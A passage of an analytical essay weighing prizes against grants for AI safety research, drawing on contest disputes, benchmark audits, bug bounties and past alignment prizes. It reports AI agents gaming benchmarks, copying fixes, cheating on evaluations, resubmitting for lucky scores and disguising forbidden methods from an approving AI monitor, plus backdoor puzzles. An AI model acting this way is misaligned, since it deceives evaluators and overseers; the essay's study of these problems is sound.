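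In the summer of 2022, before the judging, organisers proposed giving ASPIRE a 90-day right of first offer on any investment in a competing team. According to FoodNavigator-USA's *Multiple semi-finalists ‘regretfully’ withdraw from XPRIZE competition following mid-contest rule change* (2023), the right also covered commercial licences, and a later revision did not satisfy the critics. One company that relied on licensing income said it could not offer a government-owned investor first refusal each time it approached a customer. By January 2023, 20 of the 31 semi-finalists remained.

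Several of the companies that left, such as Eat Just and Wildtype, had good prospects of raising money elsewhere. A team with many investors may refuse a condition that would barely matter to a team with none. The rule change therefore probably drove away some of the strongest entrants, much as a low prize does in Ding and Wolfstetter's model.

Six teams reached the final in Abu Dhabi in July 2024. According to The National (2024), judges assessed the products' taste, structure, aroma, ease of cooking, environmental footprint and similarity to meat or fish. The panel included chefs, food scientists, environmental scientists and business experts. In September the organisers told the finalists there would be no grand prize.

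The two sides disagree about what the rules required. AgFunderNews' *‘Feed the next billion’ finalists learn there is no $10m grand prize* quotes a joint statement from four finalists, who said that every team had passed all the pass/fail criteria, so the three highest-scoring teams should have won. Kantha Shelke, one of the judges, replied that no team had reached the minimum score. A contestant answered that the public guidelines contained no minimum.

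The organisers' documents partly support each side. XPRIZE (2024) says that judges had "sole and absolute discretion" over whether to declare a winner. XPRIZE's *FAQ* promises the top prize to a team that "meets or exceeds the requirements", and asks for products that replicate the sensory properties of real chicken or fish. But the finalists point to technical guidelines that asked them only to "closely mimic" certain properties. The teams reported passing the objective tests and then lost in judging. It remains unclear whether the judges applied a threshold that the rules didn't state or used the discretion the rules gave them.

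An unnamed industry source suspected that the sponsor had withheld the prize because none of the products looked worth investing in. The source admitted to speculating, and XPRIZE says that the panel was independent. Even a false suspicion can do damage, because a team that expects to be refused the prize needs a larger one to enter the next contest. Two contestants said that they would not have entered this one if they had known how it would end.

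XPRIZE counts matching the protein content of meat among the contest's achievements, but one contestant said that many teams had made products for the judges instead of for customers, because matching the protein could spoil the taste. Shelke acknowledged a similar conflict, since adding salt improves the taste but makes the food less healthy.

Judging a food on many qualities at once is still easier than judging an alignment method, because people can cook and eat the food. A sponsor could prevent this dispute by publishing the minimum score, or promising to pay the best entry whatever its quality, as in Taylor's model. Murray and colleagues (2012), who studied an XPRIZE for efficient cars, warn that sponsors can't foresee everything. For example, miles per gallon suits petrol engines but is hard to apply to a hydrogen car. The researchers expect rules to change during a long contest and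 advise sponsors to respect the people who have already committed.

### A purchase commitment for an existing vaccine

The pneumococcal advance market commitment avoided most of these problems by paying for something much easier to verify. In 2007 the World Health Organization estimated that pneumococcal disease killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. The Gates Foundation and five governments promised to pay $1.5 billion through Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, to increase the supply of vaccines against it.

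Companies competed for ten-year supply contracts at no more than $3.50 a dose. Gavi's planners expected to need 200 million doses a year, and each company's share of the $1.5 billion equaled the share of those doses it agreed to supply. A company that promised 30 million doses a year, for example, would get 15%, or $225 million, as an extra payment on its first sales. Gavi could count the doses, and doctors in richer countries were already using a vaccine.

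By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries had the pneumococcal vaccine, with enough doses for over 50 million children a year. Kremer and colleagues (2020) compared it with the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. Coverage in the eligible countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine. If the commitment caused that difference, it saved the equivalent of more than 12 million years of healthy life.

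The comparison uses only one other vaccine, which may have spread slowly for unrelated reasons. Kremer and colleagues argue that the pneumococcal vaccine is so cost-effective that even a small chance of having sped it up would justify the commitment. Critics reply that other vaccine programmes save lives more cheaply, and one estimate puts the cost at $4,722 per child saved.

For a funder of research, the more serious limitation is that the vaccine already existed. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières points out that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on the market since 2000 and other manufacturers had begun developing theirs before the commitment. The programme therefore gave them little reason to speed up their research. Christopher Snyder, an economist who studies these commitments, told Kudymowa and colleagues that this was deliberate. Economists first proposed such commitments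 for distant goals such as a malaria vaccine, then extended the idea to products that were nearly ready.

This case is good evidence that a promise to buy can expand supply, but almost none that it can produce a discovery. The closest equivalent in AI safety would be paying companies to install a monitoring tool that others had already tested.

Snyder also doubts that payment per dose suits every vaccine. A very effective Ebola vaccine might end an outbreak after a few thousand doses, and its maker would then earn less than the maker of a worse one. A fixed prize would avoid this problem. Funders could also pay for the harm that a product prevents, but people may disagree about how much of any improvement the product caused. Measuring this would be even harder for safety research, because nobody can observe how many AI disasters it prevented.

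### Why so few studies compare prizes with grants

Ederer and Manso came fairly close to comparing prizes with subsidies by having players do the same task for either a fixed wage or a share of later profits. Researchers more often compare one prize with another, or a prize with no prize. Sigurdson blames this partly on economic theory, which has mostly treated prizes as an alternative to patents. A modern prizewinner can usually have both, so empirical researchers find little to test in the theory.

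Funders also use prizes and grants for different kinds of problem. Their usual rule is to offer a prize when the goal is clear but the way to reach it isn't. If they follow this rule, prizes will go to problems with checkable answers and grants to the rest, so a study that found more success among prizes might only reflect which problems were easier to define. Many programmes also mix prizes and grants. Feed the Next Billion paid teams $3 million during the competition, partly to offset the cost of early development and travel.

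A funder could solve the selection problem by randomly assigning a large set of similar projects to either grants or prizes, but this would be expensive. Suppose, in the running example, that teams on a plain grant skip the hidden effort and succeed 5% of the time, while teams competing for a prize do the work and succeed 20% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, the funder would need about 75 projects in each group. At $100,000 per project, the experiment would cost about $15 million.

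That figure assumes perfect verification. With the blunt test, which passes 70% of real results and 30% of failures, 32% of the grant projects and 38% of the prize projects would appear to succeed. The funder would then need about 990 projects in each group, which would cost nearly $200 million in total.

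## How well AI safety results can be checked

The earlier calculations used invented error rates for the sharp and blunt tests. The best available evidence about the real rates for AI safety research comes from related areas, such as software testing, computer security and peer review at AI conferences.

### Proofs, hardware and planted puzzles

Delaney considers, subject by subject, where a prize would work. He puts compute verification (ways to show what somebody's AI chips are doing) first because a funder can describe what it wants in technical detail. He places AI control somewhere between hardware and alignment, and considers some problems in interpretability (the study of how models work internally) easy to check. He is pessimistic about alignment and would probably leave out policy research, where an idea can be harder to judge than to come up with.

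The way judges would assess an entry is a better guide to how well its results can be checked than its subject is. They might run a proof checker, test a device, compare an answer with the one they planted, calculate a benchmark score or ask experts. A single subject can include results that differ widely in how well they can be checked. Interpretability, for example, includes both the backdoor puzzle and much vaguer claims about what a model is doing.

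A computer can check a formal proof by confirming that every step follows from earlier ones. A faulty proof almost never passes, a valid one almost always does, and the check costs almost nothing. But the check doesn't show whether the theorem is useful for safety. Suppose a funder wants to know that a monitor stops an AI system from copying itself to other machines. A team might prove that the monitor blocks every copying command on a certain list. Even if the proof is valid, the system could still use a command that isn't on the list. The false-positive rate that matters to the funder is the chance that judges approve a theorem with a gap like this. Judges can concentrate on the theorem's statement and definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof, but nobody knows how often they would miss the gap.

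Judges can easily measure what a hardware device for compute verification costs and whether it works as described, and Delaney suggests a prize for a prototype that meets targets for both. It is much harder to show that nobody can get round the device. The judges would have to hire attackers, and attackers who fail may not have tried the right thing. As an invented example, suppose each team of attackers has a 60% chance of finding the weakness in a flawed device. The chance that the device passes anyway (the false-positive rate) is then 40% with one team, 16% with two and about 6% with three, as long as the teams don't tend to miss the same weaknesses.

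Weaknesses in software can survive years of inspection. The developers of curl, a program for transferring data over the internet, began paying outsiders to find security flaws in 2019. By January 2026 they had paid for 81, according to *Bug bounty программа Curl закрывается из-за ИИ-слопа* (2026), an article in the Russian computing magazine Хакер. Three months later curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the project might publish close to 50 in 2026, as better AI tools exposed them. Some of those flaws will be recent, but many had probably been in the code for years. A funder could hold back part of a hardware prize and pay it later if nobody has broken the device, although teams would want more money in return for waiting.

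Planted puzzles are the easiest to judge, but finding an artificial trigger doesn't show that a method would find a fault that arose by accident in ordinary training. Delaney also warns that interpretability research may change direction within a year, leaving a prize for a particular approach irrelevant. He gives the example of sparse autoencoders, a once-popular technique for separating a model's internal activity into recognisable features.

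### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of scoring them. Benchmarks are appealing for prizes because anyone can run them and the judges have little to argue about, but their scores can be too high or too low, as two audits of coding tests show.

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from real bugs in open-source software. A model reads a description of the bug and changes the code, which must then pass hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, in which at least six engineers reviewed each one. The audit found that 59.4% of the 138 had faults in the tests or the description that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required details the description didn't mention.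 In one case, a correct solution failed unless it contained a function with a particular name.

OpenAI chose those 138 problems because its o3 model did not consistently solve them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to 82 problems, so at least 16% of the 500 are faulty. Three experts had already reviewed every problem in 2024 to remove this kind of fault.

The audit also found false positives. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions, so each had seen part of the benchmark in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If 82 problems are impossible for a model that has never seen them, an honest entrant can score at most about 84%. A prize for reaching 90% could then go only to an entrant whose model had memorised answers.

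OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, as before, but others are so thin that an incomplete fix passes. Human reviewers named thin tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent auditor estimates that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable. Leaving out the thin tests lowers OpenAI's figures to about 23% to 25%, which is closer to the auditor's estimate.

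Even so, the best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks, more than they should have managed if a quarter were impossible. Some had probably found the answers. Hyrax (2026), a company blog, reports that a study by the coding firm Cursor found that 63% of one model's successes came from looking up the fix in the project's history or on the web. When Cursor blocked both routes, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The model could therefore solve most of the tasks whose fixes it had looked up, but about one in six of its original successes depended on copying.

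Cheating can distort a measurement far more than that. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, estimated the length of tasks that the model GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how many hours they would take a skilled human. The estimate ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. If a prize had required 100 hours, whether the model qualified would have depended entirely on the scoring rule.

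Coding tests at least check whether a program runs, whereas many safety benchmarks use a language model to grade free-form answers. There is little reason to expect fewer errors from these benchmarks than from coding tests.

### How far experts agree

Experts usually judge conceptual and policy work by reading the entry and forming an opinion. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tested this kind of judgement in 2014 and 2021 by giving the same papers to two separate committees. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) reports that about half the variation in scores was subjective and that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions. About half the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round of review.

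These figures give rough error rates if we assume that a quarter of the papers deserved acceptance, that each committee accepted a quarter, and that the committees made their mistakes independently. Committees that disagreed on a quarter of decisions would then have a true-positive rate of about 0.68 and a false-positive rate of about 0.11, which is between the sharp test and the blunt one. In the running example, a prize with such judges would cost the funder about 172 per honest attempt, compared with 157 for a grant.

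The real rates may well be worse, because two committees can share a prejudice and agree on the wrong answer. But conference reviewers often work in a hurry and outside their own subject, and NeurIPS doesn't expect them to verify every line. A prize jury could do better by spending days on each entry, if it could find enough people who knew the subject.

Policy research has no comparable figures. Delaney worries that entrants will work out what a panel likes and write to please it. A policy paper can also persuade readers long before anyone learns whether its advice was good.

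### Problems that AI can already work on

Even with a reliable test, a prize isn't worthwhile if the funder can get the result more cheaply another way. A commenter raised this objection to an online essay that proposed committing billions of dollars to AI safety prizes. Under the proposal, experts would put a value on each outcome, and investors would then back teams in return for a share of the winnings. The commenter said that many alignment problems have no robust metric, and that AI researchers may already be able to work on the ones that do.

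The essay's author replied that AI is good at problems with a continuous score that shows every small improvement. The author argued that prizes should instead go to problems with an explicit goal but no known method, which the author thinks AI handles worst. One example was formally verifying a model, probably a new one built to have provable properties. For less exact goals, the author would rely on trusted judges and a looser rubric. The claim about AI's weakness is an opinion and may already be out of date for theorem proving.

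Good evidence now supports the commenter's side. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten known faults in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy. Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, and received a score based on three to five benchmarks.

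On all ten faults, the best-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 safety researchers each spent up to eight hours on an idea, covering seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated it.

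An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours therefore cost about $960, plus the chips, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. A funder with good benchmarks could pay for agents to search for solutions. It might do better to fund people who can build the benchmarks, probably through grants, because it is hard to judge whether a new benchmark measures the right thing.

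When the agents worked on a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. A prize for the best score on one test would probably have rewarded a method that did little beyond raising that score.

Kirgis and colleagues studied research that has no such score. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, along with six days and $3,000 in model fees, and asked members of the original research teams to review the resulting papers. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers judged both papers clear rejections, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and unconvincing tests, and left more than half the budget unspent. A second AI system made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions.

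The reviewers assessed only two papers, knew that an AI had written them, and had their own preferred approach. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the study with newer models. For now, AI seems much stronger where results are easy to check, and those are also the problems best suited to a prize. Neither study tests the essay author's middle case, in which the goal is explicit but there is no score along the way.

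### Repeated attempts

Cheap labour also makes it easier to pass a check by chance. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of their 1,601 runs, and in 26 of those the agent resubmitted the same method so that random variation might raise its score. A false-positive rate applies to one attempt, so a team that can make hundreds will probably have at least one accepted by mistake. The table assumes that every attempt is worthless and that the judges' mistakes are random.

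| Attempts | Chance that at least one passes the sharp test | Chance that at least one passes the blunt test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% |
| 5 | 23% | 83% |
| 20 | 64% | 99.9% |
| 150 | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |

A funder can limit each team to a few entries, but one person may enter under several names. It can also give apparent winners a second test on new problems, much as Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. If the errors in the two rounds are unrelated, a worthless entry would have a 0.25% chance of passing the sharp test both times, and an honest team would have an 81% chance.

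### What happened to bug bounties

A bug bounty is a standing prize for reporting security flaws. These reports are fairly easy to check, but machine-written submissions have already strained several bounty programmes.

Three or four of the seven members of curl's security team reviewed each report, which took between half an hour and three hours, according to Хакер. In 2025 only 5% of reports described a real vulnerability. If every reviewer spent that long, the team needed between 30 and 240 hours to find one real flaw. The average reward for a real flaw was about $1,100.

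Stenberg tried to filter the reports. According to LWN, a news site about open-source software, he asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they soon stopped admitting it. He banned some of them, but a banned user could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. The bounty ended on 31 January 2026, and Stenberg said the main aim of ending it was to remove the incentive to send badly researched reports.

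Stenberg (2026) noted in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026* that reports had become less frequent, though he thought it too early to draw conclusions. Later, reports became more frequent again and were much better. The table combines his figures with those in a later post of his that Willison (2026) quotes. The calculations are this reference's own, with the number of reports in 2024 set at 100.

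| | 2024 | 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 100 | About 225 | About 450 |
| Share that were real vulnerabilities | About 15% | 5% | 15–16% |
| Real vulnerabilities | About 15 | About 11 | About 70 |
| Reports to check for each real one | 7 | 20 | 6 or 7 |

The end of the rewards and better tools may both have contributed to the improvement. When someone asked what the project had changed, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, answered that it had changed nothing and that the tools had improved. Either way, the team ended up with far more to check than before, because good reports also take time to check.

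Submissions to HackerOne, which runs bounties for many organisations, rose by 76% in the year to March 2026, but the valid share stayed at 25%, according to the Financial Times' *Bug bounty businesses bombarded with AI slop* (2026). GitHub split its bounty into a public scheme and a private one, according to Hale's *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (2026).

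In some of its bug bounty programmes, Google now prefers a short report with a working demonstration of the bug, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. This should make reports harder to fake and easier to check. In March, Google also began demanding better proof for bugs in its open-source software, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). But on 1 October it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in the open-source programme because it was receiving a growing number of automated submissions, the vast majority of them invalid (Markovic, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, 2026).

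The criteria also affect how many entries count as false. When an AI scanner produced 45 findings about curl, the developers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). Three weren't bugs. The last had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The scanner was right 11% of the time if only vulnerabilities count, and 91% if any bug does. Safety judges will likewise have to decide how to count an entry that is useful but isn't what the prize asked for.

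A safety contest would have less protection against bad entries than a bug bounty, because reviewers can see a program crash but have no equivalent check for an alignment paper. Three days of expert review at $150 an hour costs $3,600 per entry. In the running example, a prize with the sharp test is cheaper than a grant only if checks cost less than about $41,000 per honest team. Reviewing twelve entries for every honest team would cost $43,200, making the prize more expensive than the grant even if no bad entry won.

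### AI judges

If AI writes most of the entries, a funder will want AI to read them. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro gives some idea of how well this works. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. A researcher working with AI agents then confirmed 200 of them, while human engineers, with five reviewing each task, confirmed 249. The agents fell furthest short of the engineers on thin tests, which they identified as the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, compared with 9.4% for the engineers. This weakness matters in a judge because thin tests let incomplete work pass. The engineers reviewed only tasks that the filter had flagged, so nobody knows how many faults it missed.

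The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had their drafts reviewed by AI many times. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts, although it mixed the fatal ones with minor complaints. Its verdicts don't show that it can tell good papers from bad ones, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts. Such a reviewer would have a false-positive rate of 0, but also a true-positive rate of 0. To measure the true-positive rate of AI reviewers, researchers would need to give them papers that experts consider good.

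For now, AI judges are probably more useful for screening entries than for choosing winners. As an invented example, suppose a prize receives 20 entries, one of which contains a real result, and an AI filter passes 95% of real results and 40% of worthless entries. Human experts would read between eight and nine entries on average instead of 20, but the funder would miss 5% of real results.

The filter would work less well once entrants could practise against it. When Kirgis and colleagues' agents received a bad review, they usually narrowed their claims and added caveats without rethinking the research. The AI reviewer kept rejecting their work, but a more lenient one might have accepted it. In eight of the cheating runs that Chen and colleagues found, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden method from the AI that approved its plans. None of those methods reached the top three, though Chen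 and colleagues caution that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

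## What AI safety prizes and grants have produced

People have offered prizes for AI safety research since at least 2017. Most have been small, and organisers have usually published more about who won than about what happened to the winning work. Funders now give the largest sums as grants.

### Contests for ideas

The AI Alignment Prize began in November 2017, offering $5,000 for new written work on alignment. Its three organisers liked the entries more than they had expected and raised the total to $15,000. They then opened a second round under the same rules.

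In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit, ran a contest called Eliciting Latent Knowledge. It asked how developers could train an AI system guarding a vault to tell them when it knows that a thief has fooled the cameras. Entrants proposed training methods, and the center's researchers tried to think of a case in which each method would fail. They paid for proposals that withstood the objections they already had. The judges therefore did not have to rely on taste alone, but the contest tested arguments rather than trained models, and nobody solved the problem.

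AI Alignment Awards, which ran in 2022 and 2023, covered goal misgeneralisation and corrigibility. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system learns a goal that fits its training but isn't the one its developers intended. Corrigibility is roughly an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. It advertised prizes of up to $100,000 but expected most to be between $1,000 and $20,000. About ten undergraduate and graduate students were to judge the entries first, starting from a 500-word essay. Critics warned that established researchers would find this odd, because it looked more like an essay contest than research.

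| Contest | Entries | Awards | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, first round | Over 40 | 6 | $15,000 |
| Eliciting Latent Knowledge | 197 | 56 | $274,000 |
| AI Alignment Awards | 118 | 12 | Between $57,000 and $101,000 |

The range in the last row comes from the prize sizes that AI Alignment Awards published. The judges gave five prizes of $1,000 and seven of $5,000 to $16,000, none of them close to $100,000.

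Even the most generous of these contests paid an average of only about $1,400 per entry. That might cover a few days of a researcher's time, so the contests mostly bought ideas that people already had or could develop quickly. They could still be good value if one of the ideas proved useful. But AI Alignment Awards, which paid for ideas about corrigibility, didn't create a field, though it may have helped some of its winners. Three years later, in 2026, Max Harms started a new fund for corrigibility because, by his account, hardly anyone was working on it directly.

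Two other contests offered prizes for changing the funder's mind. The Future Fund, the FTX charity, offered $500,000 for analysis that moved its published probabilities past set thresholds. For example, it put the chance of human-level AI by 2043 at 20% and would pay if someone persuaded it that the right figure was 10% or 45%. After the fund collapsed, the *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* offered prizes of $25,000 to $50,000 and also assessed essays by whether they changed a judge's beliefs. Judges can apply this test without outside evidence, but it can reward an essay that is persuasive and wrong.

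Contests like these may be better at identifying talented people than at answering research questions. Austin, a commenter on Delaney's post, has become more sceptical of essay prizes since the Future Fund's time but thinks prizes are very good at revealing talent. He recalls an essay competition whose organisers, he thinks, hired the winner as an editor. Cambridge Digital Minds' *Inter-AI Morality Prize*, open until May 2027, seems to take advantage of this. It offers follow-on funding as well as three prizes for research on how AI systems treat one another, with $20,000 for first place. A contestant can therefore use a modest piece of work to show ability that would be hard to convey in a grant application.

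### Contests with a score or a known answer

The Inverse Scaling Prize offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Its organisers could check for this by running each task on models of several sizes, but a panel still had to decide which tasks mattered. Eleven tasks won prizes, all of them third prizes of $5,000, so the contest paid out about a fifth of what it had offered. Researchers at Google then tested still larger models and found that performance improved again on six of the eleven tasks. The effect was real for the models originally tested, but the prize gave funders less warning about future models than it had seemed to.

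In 2022 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, offered $20,000 for short arguments about AI risk and another $20,000 for materials explaining the subject to the public. It also announced prizes for ideas for safety benchmarks. Rethink Priorities, a research group, reports that participation in the center's contests depended heavily on whether the topic counted as mainstream research. The center later ran a larger competition, SafeBench, which awarded $250,000 to eight benchmarks in 2025. One winner, a set of hacking tasks called Cybench, is a rare case of prizewinning work that people clearly use, because AI developers and government testers have run it on new models. However, Cybench was published months before it won, so its use is weak evidence that the prize produced anything.

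The Jane Street backdoor puzzle seemed the easiest contest to judge, because the organisers had planted the answers themselves. Entrants had three large models to investigate and a smaller one to practise on. According to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, an entrant's account that summarises the official results, about 15 people found the trigger in the practice model, three fully solved the first large model, and nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two.

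Kruger (2026) had claimed more in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, announcing that his submission solved all three large models and the practice one. If the backdoors had arisen by accident, the judges would have had to decide for themselves whether Kruger had found the real trigger or only some strange behaviour.

The planted answers were less exact than they sound. In the practice model, the first 15 digits of pi were meant to trigger a response of the golden ratio. But the model often gave the same response when someone merely mentioned pi, so an entrant could produce the hidden behaviour without finding the intended trigger. Entrants also didn't know what a solution would look like. Kruger spent considerable effort looking for a secret password or token, as in a computer security contest, but there wasn't one. The deposits discussed earlier work only if teams can tell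 whether their own results are real, and even this puzzle didn't fully meet that condition.

It was also expensive to set up. According to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the organisers apparently used 20,000 GPU hours (GPUs are the chips used to train AI models). At an assumed $2 to $3 an hour, that would cost $40,000 to $60,000, about as much as the $50,000 in prize money. A funder that plants an answer saves money on judging but has to spend money preparing the problem.

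The models had 671 billion parameters each, far too many to run on an ordinary computer. The organisers let entrants question the models and view some of their internal activity online. In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, another entrant reports having no success this way and progressing only with methods that work directly on the model's internals. Entrants without access to a lot of hardware were probably at a disadvantage, even though a prize is supposed to reach people the funder doesn't know.

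A smaller puzzle, *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* from the training organisation BlueDot, avoids that problem. Its first task, which had a known answer, asked entrants which of eight features a model represented in an unusual way. The last task was to train a model with an even stranger representation. Entrants had to define and defend what made theirs more interesting, so the result depended on the judges' opinion. BlueDot offered $1,000 for first place and $750 for second.

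### Safety bounties

A safety bounty is a bug bounty for bad behaviour by an AI system. OpenAI ran an early version in 2022, the ChatGPT Feedback Contest, which asked users to report harmful or unexpected outputs. An internal panel scored the reports for novelty and for what they revealed about real-world risks. According to a 2023 report from Rethink Priorities, OpenAI received 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 each in credit for using its models.

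OpenAI learned very little from the contest. One researcher told Rethink Priorities that no entry had provided a valuable update, although some gave further examples of known problems. The researcher blamed the contest's design more than the idea of holding one, and would ask future entrants to submit several examples that point to a single underlying fault. That would reduce the number of entries, make each one more informative, and make a lucky find less likely to win.

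OpenAI didn't publish the entries. Bounties in general have this weakness, since a company can require secrecy in return for payment, and some of the people it pays might otherwise have published what they found. If other developers' models have the same fault, a private bounty could leave those developers worse informed than no bounty would.

Developers have since run larger contests, including one by OpenAI for its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download. *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* reports more than 600 submissions and volunteer judges from leading AI companies. Fifteen teams, chosen from the winners and honourable mentions, presented their work afterwards. It is much harder to find out whether the contest led to changes in later models.

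Rethink Priorities recommended a different design, in which an independent body defines a dangerous capability and pays anyone who can get a public model to display it. It estimated that a trial would cost up to $500,000 and take four months of staff time, and suggested rewards of up to $1 million. This criterion would be much clearer than "useful feedback". But the bounty would pay people to produce dangerous behaviour, and Rethink Priorities thought the risk might eventually outweigh the benefit.

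### Paying for finished work on corrigibility

The Corrigibility Research Fund is the clearest recent example of retroactive funding for alignment. In *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026), Harms promises at least $200,000 for 2026, split about equally between grants and prizes. Researchers don't apply for the prizes. Harms looks for good papers and posts, and accepts suggestions by email.

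Harms gave out $27,000 in corrigibility prizes in July and another $48,000 on 30 September. *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026) names about two dozen winners in roughly a dozen teams, or about $3,000 per winner. The largest award described in detail was $14,000 to Rubi Hudson for a method of changing an AI system's goals so that it accepts later corrections. Harms thought this was perhaps the clearest advance of the past year, though he didn't consider any of the year's publications a huge leap.

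Harms calls the awards more ad hoc than he would like, says they reflect only his own view, and warns readers not to take the size of any prize too seriously. He deliberately passed over several of the best-known thinkers on the subject, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, because he preferred to help less established people. This is a sensible use of a small budget, and it goes against the tendency of scientific prizes to become concentrated in an elite. But it means that researchers can't predict the awards from the quality of the work alone.

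The awards can't have prompted work that predates the fund, such as Hudson's paper, which appeared the year before. A commenter on another AI prize similarly objected to rewarding a 67-page paper that was already under way, if the point was to encourage work that wouldn't otherwise have happened. Another commenter replied that it would be hard to reward only such work without strange side effects, and that judges should probably just reward quality.

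Harms says the prizes should become regular, predictable and large, so that researchers aim for them in later years. He hopes to give more than $60,000 in December, and work that has already won can win again. For now, a researcher has to guess both whether the fund will still exist and what Harms will like. If they thought they had a one-in-five chance of winning $3,000, their expected prize would be $600. The awards may still draw attention to the subject or help winners get funding elsewhere.

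### Grants, large and small

The Corrigibility Research Fund received over 100 applications for a total of about $2.5 million. *Corrigibility Research Fund grantees round 1* (Harms, 2026) lists the eight successful ones, which received grants of $1,500 to $35,000, totaling $132,000. The projects include a benchmark, an attempt at a mathematical definition and a set of games.

Harms expects that many of the grantees, most of whom are not established in AI safety, may not deliver much. He regards this as a good sign, because the fund exists partly to bring outsiders into the field. He would also value a change in someone's career more than the work the first grant pays for, and a prize for a specified result doesn't directly reward such a change. Several successful applicants sent in early drafts, heard his objections and returned with much better ideas. Grant-makers can improve research this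 way before it starts, which prize judges normally can't do because they see the work only after it is finished.

He also worries that AI companies could use a grantee's benchmark to make their systems look corrigible when they are not. This is the same problem of tuning to the test, but here it would be done by developers who never received the funder's money.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a much bigger programme, the Alignment Project. AISI received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The total available was £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. If all of it went to those 60 projects, the average would be £450,000. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four Canadian projects that get much less, $165,000 for a year with a possible second year. Because funding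 can stop after a year, these grants are a little like milestone payments, though the announcement lists no result that a team has to achieve.

One of the Canadian projects aims to estimate the rates of failures too rare to show up in ordinary testing. Success would make other safety claims easier to check, which fits the earlier suggestion that grants are a good way to pay for better tests. The 60 projects received their first funding in February 2026, so it is too early to judge most of them by their results.

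A second round was due to open last summer, according to the February press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* from the UK's science and technology department (DSIT). AISI now says in *The Alignment Project* that applications are closed and that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. Although a grant is safer than a prize for a team that already has the grant, researchers preparing for a future grant may find it as unreliable as a future prize.

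The largest grant covered here is $160 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) to one organisation, Resolution. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million of basic funding for alignment research and another $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. The grant is more than 2,000 times as large as the two rounds of corrigibility prizes combined.

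The conditions concern what Resolution can spend, whatever it discovers. They protect the foundation against paying for researchers who never arrive, which is easy to check, but not against paying for research that fails. That may be reasonable, because Resolution intends either to make progress towards alignment that people can trust more or to find evidence of why alignment is hard. Finding a serious obstacle could be very valuable to everyone else, but a prize for solving alignment would pay nothing for it.

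Resolution also argues that theory offers more ways to check an answer than experiments that aim to raise a benchmark score. If so, a funder could pay part of such a grant when the team produces a proof or counterexample that outsiders can verify, as long as it answers the right question.

### The cost of choosing

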